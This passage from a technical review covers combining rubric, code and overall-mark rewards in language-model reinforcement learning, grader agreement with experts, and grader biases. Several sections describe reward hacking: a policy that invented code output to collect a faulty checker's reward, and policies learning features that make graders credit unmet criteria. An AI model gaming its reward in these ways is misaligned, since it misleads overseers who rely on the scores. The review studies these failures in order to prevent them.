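Their mathematics experiment shows more clearly how normalizing rewards differs from prioritizing them. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to stay within the limit first, because that is much easier than answering correctly, and its accuracy dropped meanwhile. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard contest by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

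Liu and colleagues then gated the easier reward, the one for length, by giving it only when the answer was correct. The table shows the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Before training, the model answered 55.4% of the problems correctly and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time.

| Length reward paid | Normalization | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Total reward (GRPO) | 50.2% | 2.1% |
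| Always | Each reward (GDPO) | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | Total reward (GRPO) | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | Each reward (GDPO) | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalization and the gate each recovered about three points of accuracy, but only the two together brought the model above its starting point. In the letter example, this would mean giving the rubric score only when the dose is right, and then normalizing.

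Programs computed all the rewards in these experiments. With rubric scores, dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges the grader's mistakes.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among the criteria of a single rubric. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion, minus its average score for responses that don't. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times this gain, so equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence. But when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3% with the judge's raw scores to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that criteria with small gains are often ones the judge can barely assess, and dividing their scores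 by those gains magnifies the noise. They instead cap how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these options on science questions, using one reward for format and another for accuracy. Multiplying the two rewards works like a gate, since a response gets no reward unless it is both accurate and correctly formatted. Each score below is the average of format compliance, accuracy, and the share of responses with both, over two test sets.

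| Model | Sum | Product | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

No method performed best in every case. After training on the product of the scores, the smaller Qwen model followed the format in only 38% of its answers on the harder test set, compared with 77% after training on the sum. This is probably because a model that seldom answers correctly also seldom earns anything for good format when the scores are multiplied. Separate normalization may not have been tested fairly. Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO applies the second normalization over the group instead of the batch. With two responses, that would remove the distinction between earning one reward and earning both.

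One proposal is to combine policies instead of rewards, on the grounds that separate normalization is still a hidden form of weighting. One model learns a separate behavior for each reward, plus one that represents failure on any of them, and software mixes their predictions for every token. This method beat the others on all three models. But the reported score of 71.3 for the smaller Qwen model is too high, since its component figures average 65.9. That average is still ahead of the comparison score of 63.3, but by 2.6 points instead of 8.0. The method also needs more computation, because every token requires a prediction from each behavior.

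Yu and colleagues bring separate normalization into rubric training itself, followed by a hierarchical aggregation of the criterion scores.

### Rubric, overall mark and code

Large developers may combine more than two kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as signs that rubrics, judging models and programs all have a role in large-scale training. The paper's own reward has three parts, and the researchers tested what each one adds.

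Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Separately, a smaller model reads the prompt, lists any requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a required phrase, and turns them into Python checkers. The grader judges meaning, fact and style instead. The software tests each checker and discards it if it still fails after three rewrites. Because the rubric and the code are fixed in advance, all responses to a prompt are scored by the same standard.

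During training, a grader marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the weighted average is the rubric score *s*_r. The same model gives the response an overall mark from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, and dividing by ten gives *s*_g. The code score *s*_c is the share of checks that the response passes. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha} & \text{if the prompt has code checks} \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha} & \text{if it has none} \end{cases}$$

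The weight *α* starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues reason that an overall mark is most useful early, when responses differ widely in quality, and that the finer criteria matter more once most responses are good. They did not compare this schedule with others.

The schedule also changes how well the reward enforces a rule. Suppose each of the four letters gets an overall mark equal to its rubric score. At the start, A and C both get a reward of 0.6, above the group's average of 0.57, so training reinforces C even though it has the wrong dose. Training stops reinforcing C after about 270 steps. By the end, A gets 0.7 and C gets 0.45, which is below the average of 0.55.

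Weng and colleagues tested the parts by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, keeping everything else fixed. IFEval and IFBench measure how often responses follow exact instructions, and WritingBench uses a model to judge writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Existing preference model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
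| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The rubric accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the overall mark gained 0.6 points, and adding the code gained another 2.1. Most of the gain from the code came on the two instruction tests, which involve the kind of exact requirement the code checks, while writing improved by less than a point. The overall mark alone scored nearly as well as the rubric on IFEval (64.6) but much worse on WritingBench (53.2). No run combined the rubric and the code without the overall mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mark is needed when both are used.

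The overall mark helped far more when Weng and colleagues used the rewards to pick the best of several existing responses. On a standard test of this, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall mark alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding code raised the score only to 85.1. A developer relying on such a test would have expected the overall mark to help much more in training than it did, and the code to help less.

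A further test helps explain why code matters more than its small effect on the ranking score suggests. For 100 prompts with code checks, Weng and colleagues took 16 responses each and scored every group ten times, with and without the code score. Adding it raised the share of scorings in which the top response passed every check from 48.0% to 69.5%. It also reduced the share of cases in which a response's advantage changed sign between scorings, from 18.6% to 11.8%. A sign change means that training would encourage a response under one scoring and discourage it under another. The code score makes the reward more consistent on these prompts, but it is only one term in a sum, so a response that fails a check can still receive a high reward if its rubric score is strong.

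Combining signals also made the reward less sensitive to rubric quality. When an openly available model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the ranking score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 with the rubric alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 with all three parts of the reward.

Weng and colleagues subtract the group's average from each reward and multiply the difference by six, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a narrow spread of rewards produces small advantages. In a side experiment, this led to faster improvement than the usual formula. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, however, a model trained without the division never learned the required format. Their reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3 and their format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward probably counted for too little. Weng and colleagues had first put all their scores on the same scale.

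### Comparing responses in pairs

The schemes so far give each response a score of its own. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that such scores are hard to keep consistent across prompts and criteria, and that a judge separates good responses better by comparing two of them. Their system, OpenRS, starts from a general guideline on how to write criteria. For each pair of responses, a language model lists the important differences and writes weighted criteria about them. It then compares the two responses on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better. A program combines the verdicts:

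$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *v*_k is the verdict on criterion *k* and *w*_k its weight. Comparing every pair among 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one rollout at random as the anchor and compares the other 15 with it.

Jia and colleagues leave program-checkable requirements out of the comparison and use the checks either as a gate or as an extra term in the reward. Both can still rank a failing response too high. If the anchor is letter A, letter C may win on every point of style and score close to 2, so adding 1 point for the right dose would not put A ahead. A gate that sets failures to zero, as in the earlier example, would also go wrong, because zero here means "as good as the anchor". C would then outrank any letter that had the right dose but lost to the anchor. The gate has to give failures the lowest possible score.

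Jia and colleagues report that, on four benchmarks, OpenRS picked the better response more often than openly available reward models and trained judges, and that it gave stable gains when it replaced a reward model in training. They improved the guideline by having a model edit it repeatedly and keeping the edits that best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs.

The Qwen Team tried a simpler pairwise reward. A judge saw the environment's real output and decided whether the policy or an earlier version of it had made the closer prediction. Training was slow because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. OpenRS has a finer scale, but it writes new criteria for every pair, so the 15 scores in a group can be based on 15 different rubrics. Weng and colleagues fix the rubric in advance partly to avoid this.

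## How often graders agree with experts and with one another

None of these ways of combining scores can fix a rubric score that is wrong. Reliability means that repeated judgments of the same response agree, whether they come from one grader or several. Validity means that the grader correctly judges whether the response meets the criterion as its author intended. A grader that always accepts "take one tablet a day" as a time of day is reliable on the dosage criterion but not valid, because the phrase doesn't say when to take the tablet.

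In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe two graders that both passed a response that should have failed. The HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information, and this response consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, but returned "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed it, without an explanation. When Haiku judged a sample of HealthBench responses three times, it never changed a verdict.

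### Measuring agreement

Suppose a doctor and a grader have each judged the same 100 criteria on a batch of patient letters.

| | Doctor: met | Doctor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Grader: not met | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 75 + 10 criteria, so their raw agreement is 85%. That sounds good, but a grader that marked every criterion as met, without reading the letters, would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

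$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} = 0.48$$

Here *p*_o is the raw agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected if both had assigned verdicts at random, each in their usual proportions, which is 0.85 × 0.80 for "met" plus 0.15 × 0.20 for "not met". The grader that marks everything as met has a kappa of 0. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for more than two judges.

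F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict. It doubles the number of shared verdicts and divides by the sum of the two judges' totals, giving 150/165 = 0.91 for "met" and 20/35 = 0.57 for "not met". Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.74. It weights the rarer verdict as heavily as the common one, so the grader that marks everything as met scores 0.44.

The false negative rate is 5/80, or 6%, and the false positive rate is 10/20, or 50%. This grader credits half of the criteria that the letters fail, which is hard to guess from 85% agreement. For training, the false positive rate probably matters most, because it measures how often a policy is rewarded for something it didn't do. Studies of graders usually report kappa or macro F1.

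### Experts as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 between a grader and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of agreement. *PRBench* contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria written by professionals. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three models judged answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against each criterion. Each model's figures below are its average agreement with the two experts.

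| Grader | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI models agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does. But the experts don't agree very well with one another, even though the rubric writers had instructions to make every criterion objective. In a separate check of the rubrics, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. It seems easier to judge whether a criterion belongs in a rubric than whether an answer meets it.

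*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) sets a much harder standard for graders, with more than 7,000 specialist verdicts on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Two further specialists repeated 1,127 of the verdicts, and agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.912). None of the more than 40 grader configurations came close to that level of agreement with the specialists. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 79.2%, and none exceeded 70.2% in chemistry. Within a family, larger models did better only up to a point. GPT-4.1 nano scored 67.9%, GPT-4.1 mini 76.4% and GPT-4.1 76.3%.

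If experts had marked about half the criteria as met, a macro F1 of 0.79 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.58, close to the graders' figures on *PRBench*. So the graders may be about equally good on both benchmarks, and the large difference is in how much the experts agree with one another. Experts may agree more on *ProfBench* because reviewers sent back 41.4% of its rubric criteria for improvement. Saying that a grader is as good as an expert is a weaker claim on *PRBench*, where experts agree less, than it would be on *ProfBench*.

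OpenAI released physicians' verdicts with HealthBench so that others could test graders against them. Akyürek and colleagues note that their macro F1 scores, both for graders and between experts, are higher than those OpenAI had reported. Newer models still don't fully agree with physicians. In 2026, Han and Kim compared the majority verdict of five graders, three of them Claude models, with the physicians' majority and found a macro F1 of 0.681, or 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading instructions. The comparison excluded about 18% of the test items, mostly, it seems, because the physicians were evenly split. On another sample of HealthBench verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive models matched the physicians' majority 70.4%, 76.4% and 79.6% of the time.

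In some comparisons, model graders agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three models judged 4,052 criteria on research reports. The average kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst, and 0.622 between two analysts. This can happen when experts differ and a model's judgments fall between theirs, because the model is then closer to each expert than the experts are to one another.

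Averaging the human scores makes it easier for a grader to agree with humans more than they agree with one another. *FinTrace* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.720 between its grader and the human consensus on final answers, against 0.567 between the humans. If one analyst gives a report 3 and another gives it 5, a grader that gives it 4 matches the consensus exactly but neither analyst. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the grader understands finance better than the analysts do.

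### Repeat runs

Some disagreement with experts could be random. If so, running the grader again would often change the verdict. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 judge each response on each criterion three times. On average, 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority of the three. In Han and Kim's test on HealthBench, the rate at which two runs of the same grader gave different verdicts ranged from zero for Haiku to 8.6% for Luna. With ratings from 1 to 5 on news summaries, Luna's rate rose to 24.6%.

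Stable averages can hide some of this variation. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times, and its macro F1 varied by no more than 0.2 points. Two runs can have the same macro F1 with errors on different criteria.

For yes-or-no criteria, though, random variation between runs seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Only a few percent of a grader's verdicts change when it is run again, but on HealthBench graders disagree with the physicians' majority on 20% or more. Most of these disagreements would recur on every run, so running the same grader three times and taking the majority verdict would not remove them.

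### Graders that share their mistakes

Asking a different grader should help more, provided that it makes different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, the fast grader that returns probabilities and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of human-rated texts, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary language models. The models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). The expected share would have been 50.3% if the errors were unrelated. That baseline is high because it already accounts for biases the graders share, such as scoring a certain criterion too low. For a second grader of Jev's type, the models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, against 47.9% expected.

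Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. Where several people had rated the text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items that the raters had disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Either way, a vote among the graders would still produce the verdict that contradicts the human label. The median verdict of a group of graders was not significantly more accurate than the best single grader in any of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

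Graders can agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts. Han and Kim broke rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, found the ones on which their five graders disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of the other criteria. The table shows the results for news summaries that experts had rated. Alpha measures agreement among the graders, and tau measures how closely the ranking by their average score matches the experts' ranking.

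| Rubric | Alpha (graders with one another) | Tau (graders with experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the vague criteria made graders agree with one another more often, but it did not detectably change how often they agreed with the experts. On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, it did not clearly change either kind of agreement. The model that rewrites a vague criterion has to choose one reading, and it has no information about which one the experts intended. If graders disagree about whether "it relaxes your blood vessels" explains what the tablet is for, a rewritten criterion could make them all accept the phrase, even though the doctor wanted the letter to mention blood pressure.

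Disagreement among graders is still a useful warning that a criterion may be vague. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models disagreed on 616 criteria, and the analysts also disagreed with one another on 60.2% of those. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses no human labels to estimate how measurable each criterion is, only the share of cases in which all graders agree on it. Han and Kim report that removing the criteria that scored poorly on this measure raised agreement with human labels on another benchmark. Removing a criterion avoids the risk of rewriting it wrongly, but if it concerned something important, the policy no longer gets a reward for that. Han and Kim suggest using graders' disagreements to find the vague criteria and a small number of human verdicts to decide what they should mean.

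### One rubric, five graders

Differences between graders affect the policies trained with them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different graders, keeping the rubrics fixed. The medical and science questions and their rubrics came from Gunjal and colleagues, and each grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Before training, the model scored 25.7% on the English part of HealthBench. After training, its score ranged from 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader to 33.9% with GPT-4o mini. This 4.3-point difference is slightly larger than the 3.9-point gain from training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

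Liu and colleagues then tried pairs of graders. Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 30.7%, between the 29.6% and 33.8% that the two achieved separately. Two changes did better. The first weights each grader by its confidence, using the probabilities it assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of the rating under those probabilities. A grader that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A grader torn equally between 2 and 4 has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is then 3.67, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

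The second change filters out disputed rollouts. If the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range, the software replaces the rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group, so the policy learns nothing from it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of rollouts and raised the score from 30.7% to 34.7%. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting alone gave 33.0%, and adding the filter raised this to 36.4%, the best result.

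GPT-4o mini both trained some of these policies and graded their HealthBench answers, so Liu and colleagues had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade the same answers again.

| Graders used in training | Marked by GPT-4o mini | Marked by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights and filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average and filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
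| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemini | 29.6 | 28.5 |

Under the second marker, the best pair still scores highest, but the other pair scores below DeepSeek alone. Other results also make the filter look less dependable than the headline figures do. When GPT-4o mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only to detect disputes, the filter added just 0.3 points. With whole-number ratings instead of confidence weights, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini scored 29.5% even with the filter, which is worse than either alone. Scores also varied with the filter's threshold. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4% with no filter, 27.3% when the filter removed 2% of rollouts, 33.0% at 5% and 30.1% at 9%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would lower the score when removing 5% raised it. The medical results apparently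 come from one training run per setting, so much of this pattern may be ordinary variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues trained five policies per setting. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers don't need a grader, policies trained with the best pair of graders scored 41.2% and those trained with the best single grader scored 40.6%, a difference that isn't significant.

The graders disagreed mostly because one was more lenient. In one example from a later set of runs, a rubric required a statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Across four such runs, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the disputed cases, so the filter mainly removed responses that GPT-4o mini had graded leniently.

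### Methods from educational testing

Examiners have long faced a similar problem, because exam questions differ in difficulty and some separate strong students from weak ones better than others. Item response theory estimates these properties from the pattern of answers. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to rubrics, treating each rollout as a student and each criterion as a question:

$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a\,(z - b)\big)$$

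Here *z* is the quality of the rollout, *b* is the difficulty of the criterion, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. The function Φ turns any number into a probability and equals one half when *z* = *b*. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from the grader's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts on a rollout, given a prior that most rollouts are near average. Two letters with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards.

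For one 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets from 73.4% with the usual weighted sum to 75.1%. For two other policies, the changes were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each setting had only one training run, so these results do not yet establish a dependable gain in quality. The evidence that the method saves money is stronger, because a version that judged only the most informative half of the criteria for each group came within 0.1 points of the usual method, which judged them all.

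The method cannot distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts and measured how close the advantages stayed to the originals. Their reward kept the advantages closer than the plain share of criteria met did when the errors affected only some criteria. It did slightly worse when errors were spread over all criteria, or when the grader was more lenient towards longer responses.

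Test theory has had a clearer success outside training, in work checked against human grades. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to compare scores for search results across different queries. A model first ranked the documents for each query against one another, then answered the same five yes-or-no questions about each document. The shared questions made it possible to place the queries on a common scale. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

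That success wouldn't carry over directly to GRPO, because the calibration shifts and rescales all the scores for a query together, and GRPO's advantage formula cancels such changes. The calibration could still help a developer compare scores between prompts, for example to find those on which the policy does badly.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set overstates safety

All these tests measure a grader on responses collected in advance. Training favors the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the grader overrated it.

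Suppose that eight rollouts each leave ten criteria unmet, and that the grader wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability 0.1. The average rollout then carries 10 × 0.1 = 1 undeserved credit. The expected number for the luckiest of the eight is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left(1 - F(k)^8\right) \approx 2.5$$

where *F*(*k*) is the probability that a single rollout has at most *k* undeserved credits. The first four terms are 1.00, 0.91, 0.44 and 0.10, and the rest add almost nothing. If the rollouts are in fact equally good, GRPO reinforces the luckiest one purely because of the grader's mistakes.

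This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Independent mistakes mostly add noise, because a lucky grade for one response doesn't make the next response in the same style more likely to get one. Shared mistakes have a different effect, which depends on what shares them.

| How the mistakes fall | Average rollout | Luckiest of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| On the same criteria in all eight rollouts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
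| On all ten criteria at once, in one rollout out of ten | 1.0 | 5.7 |

GRPO cancels a mistake that all eight rollouts share. The error in the last row is the dangerous one, because the policy can learn whatever feature makes the grader credit a rollout for every criterion it didn't meet. If every rollout eventually has that feature, the grader will wrongly credit every unmet criterion, although it wrongly credited only one in ten when the developer tested it.

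A second grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If both graders have to accept a criterion and their mistakes are independent, the chance of an undeserved credit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the average number of undeserved credits in the luckiest of eight responses falls from 2.5 to about 0.6. If the second grader repeats 96% of the first one's mistakes, as the language models did with Jev's most confident errors, that average falls only to 2.4.

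The responses in a fixed test set may also be easier to judge than those the policy writes later. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude and Gemini judge research reports from three systems. Kappa between the two graders was 0.654 for the weakest system and 0.398 for the strongest, where it fell to 0.314 on the most important criteria. A grader may therefore become less dependable as the policy improves, which is a reason to keep comparing the grader with a reference panel during training, as Mahmoud and colleagues do.

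## Systematic biases of graders

The most harmful mistakes in that calculation all depended on one feature of the response. A grader is biased when its errors lean in one direction whenever a response has a certain feature, such as being long or sounding confident. Errors that fall in either direction, regardless of the response's features, are noise.

### Why a tilt does more harm than noise

Suppose that four of the eight letters in each group end with a reassuring sentence, and that the grader scores these letters 0.05 too high on average. It also makes random errors on every letter, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a single group, the random errors typically shift the difference in average score between letters with and without the sentence by about 0.14, which is enough to hide the bias. Over 1,600 groups, the random part of the average difference shrinks to 0.14/40, or 0.0035, while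 the bias remains 0.05, so the policy learns to add the sentence.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared how random and systematic grading errors affect training. Small models were trained to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with faults built into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. The outcome was worse when the program accepted any response containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A policy can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, but the policy rewarded for "python" began to write code and invent its output. The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of collapse, which could occur even when very few early responses were wrongly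 rewarded.

Noise can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that collapsed when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions. Another model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% flipped, not far below the 75.9% it reached without errors.

### Length

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) had models write missing sections of scientific papers. When the instructions set no length, the models wrote up to three times as much as the original authors, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

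Using a list of yes/no criteria probably doesn't eliminate length bias, and the bias could be worse than with an overall mark. Every added sentence has some chance of meeting another criterion, and it doesn't lower the score unless the rubric penalizes padding. A grader giving an overall mark can take padding into account. Li and colleagues didn't compare length bias in the two formats. They gave the models a target length, and strong models kept to it but spent much of their reasoning counting words. A developer could also enforce such a limit with a rule check.

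### Formatting and confident tone

Some graders give credit for the form of an answer even when it has no content. Gupta and Joshi summarize a test in which each response was only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening that introduces reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these responses, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The graders were giving yes/no verdicts on correctness, so a yes/no format alone does not prevent this error.

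Style can also account for much of the reward a policy gains in training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy using a model that scored each step of the policy's reasoning. When they rephrased the responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

Neither test used rubrics. How much a rubric helps probably depends on its criteria. A confident tone has much less room to influence the grade on "states the dose" than on "explains the treatment clearly."

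### The grader's own text

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favor their own responses even on yes/no criteria that a program can verify. Twelve models responded to 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" and to 177 programming problems. Each model then graded all the responses, one criterion at a time. For the programming problems, a criterion was a unit test that the code had to pass. The measure of self-preference was

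$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false positive rate on the grader's own responses}}{\text{average false positive rate on unrelated models' responses}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming problems, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 graders. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, because it was far more likely to make mistakes on its own code. Its ratio stayed above 7 in three of four difficulty bands when Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, so the preference probably isn't just because a strong model's faults are harder to spot. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when grading. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios exceeded 1, but only two significantly.

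Because no program can supply the correct verdicts on HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. After correcting for each grader's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model scored itself 10.9 points too high. The two Llama models, if anything, scored themselves too low. Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative weights and on those about communication or emergency referrals, and weaker on criteria about following instructions.

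Yes/no criteria reduced self-preference considerably compared with asking the grader to choose between two responses, but not compared with asking for a single score. Unusually, the grader gave that score by reading the full list of criteria and stating what fraction the response met. The result therefore suggests that separate verdicts don't reduce self-preference further once the grader has the list, but it doesn't show how they compare with a score given without a rubric. Judging one criterion at a time even led to slightly more self-preference than judging them all together. A majority vote among five graders from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

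Self-preference may do less harm in GRPO than in a ranking of models, because all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy. But if some rollouts resemble the grader's writing more than others, training moves the policy towards that style.

### Order of presentation

A grader that sees only one response can still be sensitive to order, because the marks on a scale and the criteria in a rubric must be listed in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) varied both orders with six graders. They rotated the descriptions of a five-point scale so that every mark appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first.

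The table shows how strong this bias is on scales with different numbers of marks. A value of 0 means that the grader chose all positions equally often, and a value of 1 means that it always chose the same one.

| Marks on the scale | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
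| 3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.114 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.220 |

Five of the six graders were more biased when choosing between two marks than among three or five. The two marks were descriptions of low and high quality taken from a longer scale, so the result may not apply to a yes-or-no question such as "does the letter state the dose?". Still, it is a reason to doubt that fewer options mean less bias.

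The order of the criteria also affected the scores when a grader scored several in one call. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion, and moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Grading each criterion in its own call avoids this.

These shifts can change which response scores highest. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from one fixed order of the marks with scores averaged over rotated orders, the top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and the dataset. The top response changed often even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has hardly any position bias on average, so part of the effect is instability on individual responses.

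Telling the grader to ignore the order had almost no effect. Giving it worked examples of the lowest and highest marks cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over three different orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that came from averaging over ten, while averaging ten readings in the same order achieved only 8%. During training, a developer could shuffle the order for every call without adding any calls, which would turn much of the bias into noise that averages out.

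### Wording of the criterion

A good grader should change its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. For each conversation, a language model rewrote one criterion to require the opposite, and a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same response against both versions. The grader reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another, whereas random verdicts would reverse in 50% of cases. When the criterion stayed the same but the response changed from meeting it to violating it, the grader reversed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 cases.

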